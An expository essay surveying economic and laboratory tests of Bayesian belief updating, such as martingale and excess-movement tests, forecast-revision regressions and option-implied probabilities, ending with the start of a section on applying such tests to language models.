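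Suppose a subject says 0.65 after a red ball and 0.35 after a blue one. These answers average 1/2, so she would pass a martingale test. Her mistake shows up only when her answers are compared with the 0.75 that Bayes' rule gives after a red ball, for the urns the experimenter described. She may have misread or doubted the description and applied Bayes' rule to different urns. She may have accepted the description and updated incorrectly. Or she may believe 0.75 and dislike giving confident answers.

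### Separate weights for the prior and the signal

Experimenters often summarize such answers with a regression named after the economist David Grether, who used it in 1980. It takes logarithms of the formula in Augenblick and Rabin's model of biases, which turns the powers α and β into weights:

log(posterior odds) = α × log(prior odds) + β × log(likelihood ratio) + error

The experimenter varies the priors and the urns, and estimates α and β as slopes from the answers. Under Bayes' rule both are 1. Some of the priors must differ from 1/2, because at a prior of 1/2 the log odds are zero and α has no effect.

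Suppose a subject has a prior of 1/3 and sees a signal that is right three times in four. Bayes' rule gives 0.60 after favourable evidence and 0.14 after unfavourable evidence, but she reports 0.54 and 0.22. The log odds of her answers are 0.16 and −1.27. Their sum, −1.11, equals 2α times the log of the prior odds (−0.69), so α is about 0.80. Their difference, 1.43, equals 2β times the log of 3 (1.10), so β is about 0.65.

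People in experiments typically give too little weight to both their priors and the signals they receive. Benjamin (2018) reached this conclusion in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a survey of the experiments. Underweighting priors is base-rate neglect, and he calls underweighting signals underinference. He had not expected the evidence for underinference to be so one-sided, or to hold even for small samples.

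Benjamin discusses three main theories of underinference, which correspond to the three explanations of the subject who says 0.65. The weight β doesn't show which theory is right. The first is that people have wrong beliefs about which samples an urn tends to produce, so they could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still infer too little. The second is conservatism, in which the updates themselves are too small. The third is that people are averse to holding extreme beliefs.

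The weight α is more informative because it must be 1 for a Bayesian with any fixed belief about the urns. Such a belief gives each signal a fixed likelihood ratio, so her posterior odds rise in proportion to her prior odds. The same holds for a subject who distrusts the description of the urns in the way Noor and Yang propose, as long as her trust doesn't depend on the prior. The subject above gave the same two answers as a Bayesian who thinks favourable evidence appears 57 percent of the time when the state is true and 24 percent of the time when it is false. If the experimenter keeps the urns and raises the prior to 2/3, the Bayesian with this wrong model should say 0.82 after favourable evidence and 0.53 after unfavourable evidence, while a person with an α of 0.80 and a β of 0.65 will say 0.78 and 0.46.

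An α below 1 therefore requires another explanation. The subject may not accept the stated prior of 1/3 and may treat it as 0.36. The experimenter can check this by asking for her belief before he draws a ball. If she says 1/3 and then updates as if from 0.36, the fault is in her updating or in how she reports her beliefs. A subject who pulls every answer towards 1/2 because she dislikes extreme numbers will lower α and β by the same proportion.

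A low β can even be deliberate. Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, describes updating as a compromise between staying close to the prior and fitting the evidence. A person with prior p who sees signal s chooses the belief q that minimizes

D(q ‖ p) − λ × Σ q(θ) log P(s | θ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is the importance she gives to fitting the evidence. With λ = 1, the solution is Bayes' rule. With any other λ, it is the Grether formula with α = 1 and β = λ. Some statisticians recommend a λ below 1 to people who suspect that their model of the evidence is wrong. A subject who has good reason to trust the urns gains nothing from this caution, but she may have brought the habit with her.

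### Too much from weak signals, too little from strong ones

Benjamin's survey lists more than 500 treatments with two states and symmetric signals, but Augenblick and colleagues found none among them in which a signal was right less than 60 percent of the time. To fill that gap, they ran an experiment with 500 people and 16 signal strengths, some barely more accurate than a coin toss. The subjects knew that a green deck had more spades and a purple deck had more diamonds. They saw one card and gave the probability that it came from each deck.

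Almost everyone moved in the right direction. On average, though, they inferred too much from cards that were right less than 60 percent of the time and too little from cards that were right at least two thirds of the time. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that overinference turns to underinference at 64 percent. If S is the log of the likelihood ratio, the average perceived strength is about 0.88 × S<sup>0.76</sup>. From a prior of 1/2, this curve implies the following answers:

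| Correct posterior | Posterior on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.519 |
| 0.55 | 0.565 |
| 0.64 | 0.641 |
| 0.75 | 0.720 |
| 0.90 | 0.832 |

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a person sees at once which way a card points but has only a rough impression of how strongly. Because she knows this, she adjusts her impression towards the strength she regards as typical. She therefore overestimates the strength of weak cards and underestimates the strength of strong ones.

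In one version of their model, this person applies Bayes' rule correctly to her rough impression. Suppose half the cards are right 55 percent of the time, the other half are right 85 percent of the time, and she can't tell the two kinds apart. She should go to 0.70 after every card, and she will be right 70 percent of the time overall. If an experimenter sorts her answers by the cards' true strength, he will find overinference from the weak cards and underinference from the strong ones, because she didn't know which cards were which. In the actual experiment the subjects could see what was in the decks, so their mistake was in the calculation. The result is good evidence that people misjudge how strong a signal is, and much weaker evidence that they misapply Bayes' rule once they have judged it.

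Other findings support this interpretation. The pattern was stronger among people whose answers were more erratic, who had less practice at the task, or who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning. In another treatment, subjects could buy up to three signals before making their guess. They bought more weak signals and fewer strong ones than would have earned them the most. A person who judged the signals correctly and expected to use them correctly would not have done this. Spiegler wants this kind of further commitment from anyone who offers a wrong model as an excuse. The support is not conclusive, because a general preference for buying a middling number of signals would have a similar effect.

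Simple distrust fits the results less well. A subject who thought there was about a one-in-four chance that every card was right 64 percent of the time would switch from overinference to underinference at the same point as the real subjects, and would nearly match the last two rows of the table. But she would treat a card that is right 51 percent of the time as if it were right more than 54 percent, which is over four times its true strength. The real subjects treated very weak cards as about twice as strong as they were.

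The switching point probably depends on the setting. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, attribute errors about signal strength to limited attention. People start from an impression based on experience and adjust it only for the features they notice. Neglecting one feature produces the pattern above, while neglecting several can make people overreact to both weak and strong signals.

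### The same pattern outside the laboratory

Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win in a given situation, and again after a basket. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth, when a basket matters far more. Nobody gave them any probabilities, so disbelieving the instructions can't explain their errors. They relied on their own idea of how much a basket is worth, and on average they misjudged it, at least compared with an outside statistical estimate.

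Betting and option prices have no such benchmark, so Augenblick and colleagues used excess movement instead. They again used the time left before the outcome as a proxy for signal strength, and regressed average movement on average uncertainty reduction across periods at different distances from the outcome. For Bayesians with correct models, the line has a constant of zero and a slope of 1. In both kinds of market, the constant was significantly above zero and the slope significantly below 1, which means that prices moved too much when there was little to learn and too little when there was a lot.

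The option data cover about 20 years of bets on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Until a few weeks before an option expired, uncertainty about the index hardly fell from day to day, yet the probabilities implied by option prices kept swinging. In the last two weeks, movement was no greater than uncertainty reduction. Errors in measuring uncertainty reduction would also flatten the slope, but Augenblick and colleagues calculate that this effect is small. Option prices are an imperfect record of beliefs because they also reflect how much investors will pay for protection against a crash.

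Every trader knows how much time is left, so the sorting problem from the card experiment does not arise, and a Bayesian with a correct model should pass the test however much time remains. The failure is therefore real, at least for prices. But nobody told the traders how much a first-quarter basket or a day's trading should count, so the field data are no better than other market data at separating a wrong model from wrong updating.

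### Whether subjects believe the description

If subjects distrust the experimenter's description of a signal, their updating should change when the signal is made rarer in both states with its likelihood ratio held fixed. A Bayesian who trusts the description would update by the same amount. Saeed (2026), in *Decomposing Belief Updating*, planned an experiment in which 800 people see small samples of balls and judge which of two bags they came from. Noor and Yang report that subjects updated less, on average, when the sample was rarer under both bags.

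Noor and Yang's theory predicts this for people who suspect that the samples are uninformative. A simpler explanation is that people may respond to the gap between a sample's probabilities under the two bags instead of the ratio. Suppose two thirds of the balls are red in one bag and one third in the other. A single red ball has a probability of 67 percent under the first bag and 33 percent under the second. The sequence red, blue, red has probabilities of about 15 and 7 percent. The ratio is two to one for both samples, so the correct posterior is 2/3 for both. But the gap shrinks from 33 percentage points to 7, so someone who responds to the gap will update less after the longer sample. The longer sample is also harder to think about. Saeed's questions were hypothetical, so nobody had a motive to deceive the subjects, which makes suspicion a less natural explanation than it would be for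 a message from a stranger.

Saeed's design could help separate a wrong model from wrong updating. Some subjects give only their belief about the bag, others estimate how likely the sample is under each bag, and one group sees the correct likelihoods before answering. If rare samples still have less effect in that last group, people are not simply miscalculating the likelihoods. The remaining explanations would be distrust or a mistake in combining the likelihoods with the prior.

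Hu (2026) tests trust with sequences of signals of different lengths. According to Noor and Yang, 95 percent of his subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the stated process. Sequences are useful because distrust of the process and misjudgement of signal strength affect beliefs differently as signals accumulate. Suppose two people start with a belief of 1/2 and are told that signals are right 75 percent of the time. One thinks the true figure is 62.5 percent. The other thinks it equally likely that the description is accurate and that every signal is random. After one favourable signal, both have a belief of 0.625. After six in a row, the first person's belief is about 0.96 and the second's is about 0.92. The second person's belief is lower because a random source could also have produced six favourable signals.

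The 95 percent figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of subjects who distrust the process described to them. Hu infers confidence from how people update, and complete confidence is a demanding standard. A subject who fully believes the instructions but underweights the evidence may also fail to meet it. The result rules out the view that nearly everyone updates correctly on the process they are told about, but it does not show how many subjects doubt that process and how many believe it but update incorrectly.

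### Answers that no single model can explain

The evidence of wrong updating is clearer when a person's own answers conflict, because no single wrong model can explain them all. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) asked people two kinds of questions about the same evidence. People underreacted when they judged which state was true and overreacted when they forecast future outcomes.

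Suppose a firm's monthly result averages 100 if the firm is good and 0 if it is bad, so that anyone who gives "good" a probability of 0.7 should forecast 70. Suppose also that 0.7 is the correct posterior after a strong month, but one person reports 0.6 and forecasts 80. For her answers to be consistent, she would have to believe that good firms average something like 200 and bad ones −100, and that a strong month is only weak evidence of which kind a firm is. It is much more likely that she uses one method to judge the probability and another to make the forecast.

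Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, included signals that should have no effect on beliefs because they were equally likely in both states. Subjects knew the probability of every signal in each state. One group read about a theft with two suspects, and the useless signals were details of the investigation. A second group read the same story, but the useless signals were messages saying that there was no new information. A third group saw draws from urns, with white balls as the useless signals.

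| Group | Average change after a useless signal | People who tend to reset to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Story with irrelevant clues | 0.142 | 36.7% |
| Urns with white balls | 0.103 | 21.6% |
| Story with "no information" messages | 0.051 | 8.9% |

Many people in the first group went back to exactly 0.5 after an irrelevant clue, even when their beliefs had been far from it. In Grether's formula, this is base-rate neglect with α at zero. A person who moves from 0.8 to 0.5 treats the clue as evidence against the first suspect, while one who moves from 0.2 to 0.5 treats it as evidence against the second, so no fixed likelihood ratio can explain both moves. A Bayesian could make both only if she thought the clue discredited everything she had heard before, but the subjects knew that the signals were independent given the culprit.

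That leaves wrong updating or a misunderstanding of the question. Some people may have reported what they inferred from the clue alone, when the experimenters wanted their overall belief. People are more likely to make that mistake after an irrelevant clue than after a message that there is nothing new, which would explain why resets almost vanished in the second group. A movement test can't distinguish the two causes, because each reset from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 0.18 to excess movement in either case.

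### Choosing between accounts of the evidence

*Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) comes closest to isolating the updating step. Subjects saw a signal and two competing accounts of how it was generated. A random draw had determined which account was true. The experimenters also gave subjects the correct posterior under each account, so nobody could go wrong by misreading one of them. Subjects only had to decide how much weight each account deserved after the signal.

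In a variation on the drug trial, the drug works with probability 1/2, and two accounts of its early effects are equally likely. On the first account, a working drug helps at once, so 90 percent of patients improve at first if the drug works and 60 percent if it is useless. On the second, a working drug makes patients feel worse before they get better, so 10 percent improve at first if it works and 40 percent if it is useless. Under the first account, an early improvement raises the probability that the drug works to 0.6 and a decline lowers it to 0.2. Under the second, an improvement lowers it to 0.2 and a decline raises it to 0.6.

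Averaged over the two accounts, half of patients improve whether or not the drug works, so the result is uninformative and a Bayesian stays at 0.5. But an improvement is three times as likely under the first account as under the second, and a decline is three times as likely under the second. A person who adopts whichever account fits better will end at 0.6 after either result. Aina and Schneider's subjects fell mainly into four groups:

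| Rule | Belief after an improvement | Belief after a decline | Share of answers in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put all weight on the better-fitting account | 0.6 | 0.6 | About a third |
| Weight the accounts as before the signal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 18% |
| Put all weight on the worse-fitting account | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12% |
| Bayes' rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% |

The beliefs in the table come from the drug example, and the shares come from the experiment, which used balls and urns. Because subjects faced some pairs of accounts twice, Aina and Schneider could often compare a person's answers after each of the two possible signals. In half of these comparisons, both answers were on the same side of the prior.

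Such answers violate Shmaya and Yariv's range condition, so no belief about the frequencies of the two signals can justify them. Doubt about the random draw cannot justify them either. A subject who was sure of the first account throughout would raise her answer to 0.6 after an improvement and lower it to 0.2 after a decline. If she started with any other odds on the two accounts, Bayes' rule would also put her answers on opposite sides of the prior or leave both equal to it. Molavi's unseen signal is not a plausible explanation when the experimenter has listed every signal.

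Careless answers are a more serious alternative. If the correct posterior is close to the prior after both signals, random errors will put both answers on the same side of the prior about half the time. But the answers clustered at the values that the rules predict, and random errors would have scattered them. More than 40 percent of subjects followed the same rule in all seven tasks. The most common rule also stayed the same when Aina and Schneider added a third account whose prediction was the correct Bayesian answer.

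This is the best evidence among these experiments that people update incorrectly on a model they understand. But it concerns only one step, using the signal to judge the accounts themselves, which people either failed to do or did too aggressively. The experiment provides little evidence about how well they would have updated with a single account.

### What people expect others to believe

None of these experiments measures the subjective average, which is the average that must satisfy the martingale property whenever a person is Bayesian. *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025) measures something close to it. One participant, called Anne, predicts the beliefs of another, called Bob, about factual statements, some of them political. She knows Bob's prior and the accuracy of his source. She also sees his signal in some treatments, but predicts his posterior without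 it in others.

When Anne and Bob had the same prior, Anne expected Bob's average posterior to equal it, however accurate his source was. Bayes' rule requires this answer, but it is also the easiest one to give, since "no change" takes no calculation. The cases in which their priors differed are therefore more revealing. In those cases, Anne should expect the evidence to move Bob towards her own view, and to move him further if his source is more accurate. The colleague, for example, expected the doctor to move from 0.5 to 0.575 with a source that is right 75 percent of the time. With the same priors and a source that is right 95 percent of the time, the figure would be 0.743. The participants did expect Bob to move towards them, but the accuracy of the source made little difference to how far.

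Anne gave too little weight to both the prior and the signal in her own updating, and she expected Bob to do the same. Yet she expected no drift in his beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with that underweighting. Suppose they both start at 0.8 and the source is right three times in four. With weights of 0.80 on the prior and 0.65 on the signal, as for the subject in the regression example, Bob's average posterior would be about 0.77. If Anne foresaw his responses accurately, she should have expected a small fall. An experiment could easily miss a drift of three percentage points, so the finding shows that people's forecasts for others are roughly plausible in Bohren and Hauser's sense, but not that they come from a Bayesian model.

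Some participants began at 0 or 100 percent and changed their estimates when they saw contrary evidence. They knew the source could be wrong, so Bayesian updating would have left those estimates unchanged. Changing them was a mistake unless the participants had meant only "very unlikely" by "0 percent", and even a laboratory experiment cannot rule that out from the number alone.

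## Whether learning about an unknown process explains predictable forecasts and prices

Most economic forecasts are expected values. A forecaster might say that interest rates will average 4 percent next year. Share prices also depend on expected values, since buyers consider what they expect the company to pay out. A Bayesian's expected values have the martingale property, like her probabilities. But they are harder to test because expected profits and prices have no fixed range, unlike probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1.

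### Why expected values need a scale

Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of expected values, however erratic, can be almost certain to occur under some signal process. For example, an analyst's forecast of a company's annual profit might alternate between $2 million and $3 million, changing a hundred times. Before each rise, she could have given a 99.9 percent probability to news that would raise her forecast to $3 million and a 0.1 percent probability to news of a $997 million loss. Her expected next forecast, in millions of dollars, was then 0.999 × 3 − 0.001 × 997 = 2, as the martingale property requires. Before each fall, she could likewise have given a 0.1 percent probability to news of a $1,002 million profit. If these probabilities were right, there was about a 90 percent chance that neither extreme would occur and her forecast would change a hundred times.

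The remedy is to find out how uncertain she was. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected sum of squared changes in a forecast equals the expected fall in its variance. If the analyst feared such extremes, the standard deviation of her initial forecast must have been more than $300 million. If she had instead put it at $1 million, the squared changes, measured in millions of dollars, would sum to at most 1 on average. The squares of a hundred $1 million changes sum to 100, and a sum that large would occur at most 1 percent of the time.

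The range of possible values also limits how much forecasts can change. If the lowest possible value is a, the highest is b and the first forecast is v, the squared changes add up to at most (b − v)(v − a) on average. For a profit between zero and $5 million and a first forecast of $2 million, this limit is 3 × 2 = 6, so the hundred changes would happen at most 6 percent of the time.

Many records of forecasts contain neither a variance nor a range, so economists who use them usually test whether changes in the forecasts are predictable, not whether they are too large. The problem of scale affects this test too. A forecast that rises every month for ten years may come from a Bayesian who correctly allowed for a crash that didn't happen in those years.

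### Revisions and errors in economic forecasts

In 1987, the economist William Nordhaus proposed checking whether one revision of a forecast predicts the next. Write F<sub>t</sub> for the forecast made at date t of a quantity y on a fixed later date. The check estimates

F<sub>t+1</sub> − F<sub>t</sub> = a + b × (F<sub>t</sub> − F<sub>t−1</sub>) + error

Both a and b should be zero for a Bayesian who knows the process that generates y. A positive b means she reacts too slowly to news. The check doesn't require data on outcomes, which helps because governments often revise their growth figures years later.

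Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko's 2015 test uses the outcome instead of the next forecast:

y − F<sub>t</sub> = α + β × (F<sub>t</sub> − F<sub>t−1</sub>) + error

Again, both coefficients should be zero. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2022) ran this regression on average forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate between 1981 and 2019, taken from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey. For forecasts three quarters ahead, β was 0.62, with a standard error of 0.16. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, the actual rate tended to exceed the new forecast by 0.62 points. By contrast, the Congressional Budget Office's growth forecasts suggest overreaction at long horizons, with a β of −1.63 four years ahead.

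A positive β in an average forecast can arise even if every forecaster is a Bayesian who knows the process. Suppose news should raise everyone's forecast from 2 to 3 percent, but half the forecasters hear it this month and half next month. The average goes to 2.5 and then to 3. The first revision of 0.5 predicts a remaining error of 0.5, so β is 1. Coibion and Gorodnichenko favoured this kind of explanation. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* recounts that they attributed their results to limited information and thought irrationality an unlikely cause.

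Farmer and colleagues doubt that this applies to professionals, who read the news every day and can look up the interest rate exactly. It also can't explain underreaction by individuals. Fuhrer studied individual answers in two surveys of professional forecasters and one of American consumers, and found that people revised their forecasts inefficiently and reacted too little to news. But Farmer and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bordalo and others in which individual professionals tended to overreact, though not when forecasting interest rates.

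Reported forecasts may also differ from what forecasters believe. Baley and Turen (2024) model Bayesian forecasters who are reluctant to revise and who care how their forecasts compare with others'. A forecaster who now expects 3 percent but doesn't want to stand out might report 2.5 this month and 3 the next. Her revisions would be predictable even if changes in her beliefs were not.

### Prices that move more than dividends

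Robert Shiller's 1981 test compares a stock price with the dividends that investors later received. If investors discount future dividends at a constant rate r, the price should be the expected value of

p*<sub>t</sub> = D<sub>t+1</sub>/(1 + r) + D<sub>t+2</sub>/(1 + r)² + …

where D is the dividend. The actual value of p* equals the price plus a forecast error. If investors know the process, the error is uncorrelated with the price, so

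variance of p* = variance of p + variance of the error

The price should therefore vary less than p*. Shiller found that it varied more, and estimated that prices were five to thirteen times as volatile as news about dividends could justify.

LeRoy (2018), in *Excess Volatility Tests*, describes two lines of criticism, one about the tests' statistics and the other about their assumption of a constant discount rate. A share that pays $1 a year forever is worth $20 at a discount rate of 5 percent and $25 at 4 percent, so its price can rise by 25 percent without any news about dividends. Cochrane argues that volatility tests only test particular models of the discount rate and are equivalent to testing whether returns are predictable. Eugene Fama made a similar point in 1991. In a passage that Augenblick and Lazarus quote, he accepted that such tests show expected returns vary but wrote that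 they "give no help" in deciding whether the variation is rational.

Changing discount rates don't explain why forecasts of interest rates or growth would be predictably wrong. But Shiller's test and the forecast tests both assume that people know the process, including its long-run average and how long shocks last.

### A Bayesian who has to learn the average

A forecaster knows that inflation varies around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, but she doesn't know the average. Her best guess is 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The rule for combining normal distributions gives her prior the weight of (2/1)² = 4 years of data. After n years, her forecast for any later year is

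(4 × 2 + sum of the inflation rates so far) / (4 + n)

The true average is 4 percent, and the first five years go as follows:

| Year | Inflation | Forecast beforehand | Error | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.20 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.71 | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.13 | 0.88 | 3.22 |

Every revision is upwards and every error is positive, although she applies Bayes' rule correctly and her model is not misspecified. She had no reason to expect this trend, because she thought average inflation was as likely to be zero as 4 percent, and if it had been zero, her forecasts would have tended to fall by similar amounts. An economist who looks back and sees that inflation averaged about 4 percent may conclude that she was slow to learn, but the economist sees only one of these cases, like an analyst who has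 data on a single drug that works.

Lewellen and Shanken (2002), in *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency*, apply this idea to share prices. In their basic model, dividends vary around a fixed average that investors must estimate. If investors start with no information and don't mind risk, the price is the average dividend so far divided by the interest rate. After nine years of dividends averaging 6 cents, with an interest rate of 5 percent, a share costs $1.20. If the true average is 5 cents, the tenth dividend will, on average, bring the estimate down to 5.9 cents and the price to $1.18. In general,

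expected change in price = (true average − average so far) / (r × (t + 1))

where t is the number of years of data. High prices therefore tend to precede falls, and a researcher with the full record can detect this. Investors know that their errors will eventually be corrected, but they can't tell whether today's price is too high or too low.

Learning can also make prices fail Shiller's test. Lewellen and Shanken consider dividends with an average of 5 cents and a standard deviation of 10 cents. After ten years, the price has a standard deviation of about 63 cents across possible histories, compared with 31 cents for p*. The price remains more variable than p* for the first 40 years.

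Lewellen and Shanken argue that the common safeguard of testing only trading rules that investors could have followed at the time isn't enough. In their model, a person who holds the share only when past dividends average less than some cutoff makes a profit on average, whatever the cutoff and the true average dividend. Yet investors who update by Bayes' rule expect no profit from this strategy.

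This last result depends on how the model represents having no information. Its investors start with a "diffuse" prior, which spreads belief evenly over every number from minus infinity to infinity, so its probabilities can't add up to 1. If they started with a prior whose probabilities did add up to 1, the rule's profit would be zero when averaged over the possible values of the mean dividend, weighted by that prior. The rule could then make money for some values only by losing money for others. Lewellen and Shanken say that their results with the diffuse prior are only illustrative, and that with other priors past price changes may continue, reverse or do neither.

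### Why learning might take decades

One objection to the learning explanation is that people should learn a fixed average fairly quickly. In Lewellen and Shanken's basic model, the covariance between consecutive annual returns after a hundred years is about one-ninetieth of what it is after ten. They therefore also consider dividends whose average keeps changing, so investors never finish learning.

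Farmer and colleagues instead propose that some fixed features of an economy are very hard to learn. In their model, forecasters believe the interest rate is the sum of two parts. Shocks to one part are permanent, while shocks to the other fade, with a fraction ρ surviving each quarter. The forecasters don't know ρ or the permanent part's share of the variance of new shocks, γ.

These unknowns matter most for long-range forecasts. Suppose the rate jumps from 4 to 5 percent and everyone treats the rise as temporary. If ρ is 0.76, a third of the rise should remain after a year, so the forecast is 4.33 percent. If ρ is 0.95, the forecast is 4.81 percent. A forecaster who believes ρ is 0.76 when it is 0.95 will revise too little after every shock, and her errors will tend to have the same sign for several quarters in a row.

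A forecaster learns little about ρ or γ from each quarter's data because their effects are hard to tell apart. If rates stay high for longer than expected, temporary shocks may last longer than the forecaster thought, or more of the shocks may be permanent. Both explanations fit recent quarters about equally well, but they imply different rates in the distant future.

In the model, forecasters start with priors in 1951 and update by Bayes' rule as actual interest rates come in. Farmer and colleagues then apply the standard tests to the model's forecasts. They also calculate the bond yields that these forecasts would imply if a long-term yield equaled the average short-term rate that investors expect, plus a constant. On that assumption, long-term yields should rise when they are unusually far above short-term ones, but in reality they tend to fall.

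| Test | Value if people know the process | Actual data | Learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, four quarters ahead (percentage points) | 0 | −0.70 | −0.51 |
| Effect of the last error on the next, one quarter ahead | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Effect of a revision on the error, three quarters ahead | 0 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Effect of the yield gap on the change in the ten-year yield | 1 | −2.75 | −2.55 |

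The model also reproduces particular episodes. When rates were falling in 1985–1987, the professionals kept expecting them to rise, and so do the model's forecasters. The model does less well in 2012–2015, when the Federal Reserve announced its plans in advance, because its forecasters use only past interest rates.

A similar model of economic growth only partly matches the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts. Four years ahead, growth has tended to be lower when the office forecast it to be higher, with a slope of −0.42, close to the model's −0.38. But the model's forecasts two years ahead are too high by 1.65 points on average, compared with 0.27 for the office's.

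### Whether the priors are believable

The match in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Farmer and colleagues searched for the priors that best reproduced the test results. For interest rates, they chose four numbers to fit 29 estimates. The fit is still an achievement, since four numbers could not fit every possible set of 29 estimates, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether the priors are plausible.

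Farmer and colleagues defend the forecasters' priors mainly on historical grounds. Except in wartime, the United States had been on a gold or silver standard for almost its entire history, and interest rates had been fairly stable. A forecaster in 1951 could reasonably think that most changes would soon fade. Nothing in the record resembled the long rise in rates that followed, or the long fall after the early 1980s. Farmer and colleagues also find that wider priors would have made the anomalies smaller but changed the typical forecast error by no more than 1 percent, so forecasters had little to gain from them.

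The priors are narrower than Farmer and colleagues suggest when they call them "quite dispersed". The prior for ρ is centred on 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.07. By the end of the period, the model's estimate is about 0.9, two standard deviations higher. A forecaster with this prior would have assigned a probability of only about 2 percent to a value that high. That is unlikely but not absurd, and it counts as one unlikely event because everyone was forecasting the same interest rate.

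The simulation of how slowly people learn uses a much stranger prior. The true ρ is 0.95, but the forecasters start with a prior centred on 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a value that high a chance of about one in 50 million. After almost 70 years they are still well short of the truth, but most people who started with a more moderate prior would presumably have been closer. In another simulation, forecasters start with priors centred on the truth and their errors are essentially unpredictable, so the anomalies come from priors centred on the wrong value, not from learning itself. Forecasters who start out expecting shocks to last too long overreact instead.

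Learning about an unknown process can't plausibly explain every failed test, because a Bayesian always expects her own future forecasts to pass. The more decisively they fail, the more the outcome must have surprised her.

The learning explanation also predicts where anomalies should occur. Farmer and colleagues expect people to learn quickly when shocks don't last long or when the same pattern keeps recurring, as in daily and seasonal weather. Decades of predictable errors in forecasts of such things would count against the explanation. Their account fits the results of a 2010 study they cite by Patton and Timmermann, which found that forecasters disagree most about the distant future and that these disagreements persist, as one would expect if forecasters' priors differ.

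Fuhrer's results are harder to reconcile with the model. He found that survey respondents forget past information quickly and seem to anchor on long-run averages or other salient figures, whereas the forecaster in the inflation example gives every past year the same weight. A Bayesian would discount old data quickly only if she thought the process kept changing, but Farmer and colleagues' forecasters believe ρ and γ are fixed. Their model also doesn't explain why individuals overreact in some surveys while the average underreacts. Farmer and colleagues suggest adding a bias towards overreaction, which would mean giving up the claim that people update by Bayes' rule.

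The main results come from the 2022 draft. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024), the published version, still argues that the anomalies arise because professional forecasters don't know the process.

### Option prices and the value of a dollar in bad times

Index options provide a test that avoids the problem of scale. An index option's payoff depends on the level of the stock market on a fixed date. By comparing the prices of options with different terms, an analyst can work out the price of a dollar paid only if the market's return falls in a certain range. The relative prices of such dollars act like probabilities and lie between 0 and 1.

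They are not quite beliefs, however, because people value a dollar more when the market has done badly. Augenblick and Lazarus write φ for the value of a dollar in the worse of two outcomes relative to its value in the better one. In their coin example, a φ of 3 turns an actual probability of 1/4 into an implied probability of 1/2 and creates excess movement, although the investor's beliefs are correct. But there is a limit:

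expected excess movement ≤ (implied probability − actual probability) × implied probability

where both probabilities are those at the start. In the example the limit is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. A higher φ raises it, but never above the square of the implied probability, which is 1/4 here.

Augenblick and Lazarus applied their method to S&P 500 options after removing an estimate of short-term trading noise. Movement still routinely exceeded the limits for any reasonable φ. They also used further information about how prices move to derive a tighter limit, which no value of φ could satisfy in many cases. Unlike Shiller's test, theirs allows for changes in interest rates and in the general level of risk.

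It does assume that φ stays constant over the life of an option. Implied probabilities could swing widely without any change in beliefs if φ kept jumping between 9 and 1/9. But investors would then be predictably raising and lowering the value they place on a dollar in the same future circumstances, which is also irrational. In Augenblick and Lazarus's simulations, rational changes in φ had little effect. They also found that excess movement was strongly related to indicators of overreaction and had no detectable relation to indicators of changes in φ. Because nobody observes φ directly, this second finding depends on how well the indicators track it. An updated version, *Excess Movement in Option-Implied Beliefs* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2025), concludes that the stock index itself is significantly too volatile.

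Since a wrong prior distorts the odds in the same way as φ, the limits also apply to investors with wrong priors, as long as they interpret the news correctly. Investors who are still learning how to interpret the news could exceed the limits. Such learning is a less convincing explanation for option traders than for forecasters of interest rates. Options expire regularly, so traders can compare many past price swings with what the market did next, and by Farmer and colleagues' criterion they should learn quickly from a recurring pattern. The frequency of crashes is an exception, because there have been so few.

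Researchers can avoid the problem of risk by asking investors what they expect. Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus compare investors' expectations of returns in a later period with the short-term expectations they hold when that period arrives. For a Bayesian who knows the process, the two should be equal on average. In bad times, investors' expectations for the later period are higher than the ones they go on to hold. They may expect a return of 9 percent for the year after next, for example, but only 7 percent when that year comes. They may be overreacting to the bad times, or they may be updating correctly from a mistaken belief about how long high expected returns last.

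## What the test shows about language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A researcher can therefore save a text at any point and have the model continue it from that point a hundred separate times. Researchers can't do this with people, because people remember their first attempt.

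Whether running a language model many times makes the martingale test more informative depends on where the new evidence comes from. If the model looks up news about an election, every run concerns the same election, so its average belief should drift towards the truth even if the model is a perfect Bayesian. But if the model generates the evidence itself, each signal occurs exactly as often as the model's own probabilities imply. Averaging over the true process is then the same as averaging over the model's own probabilities, so a failure can't be explained by the model being wrong about how the evidence arises.

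### Evidence that a model generates itself

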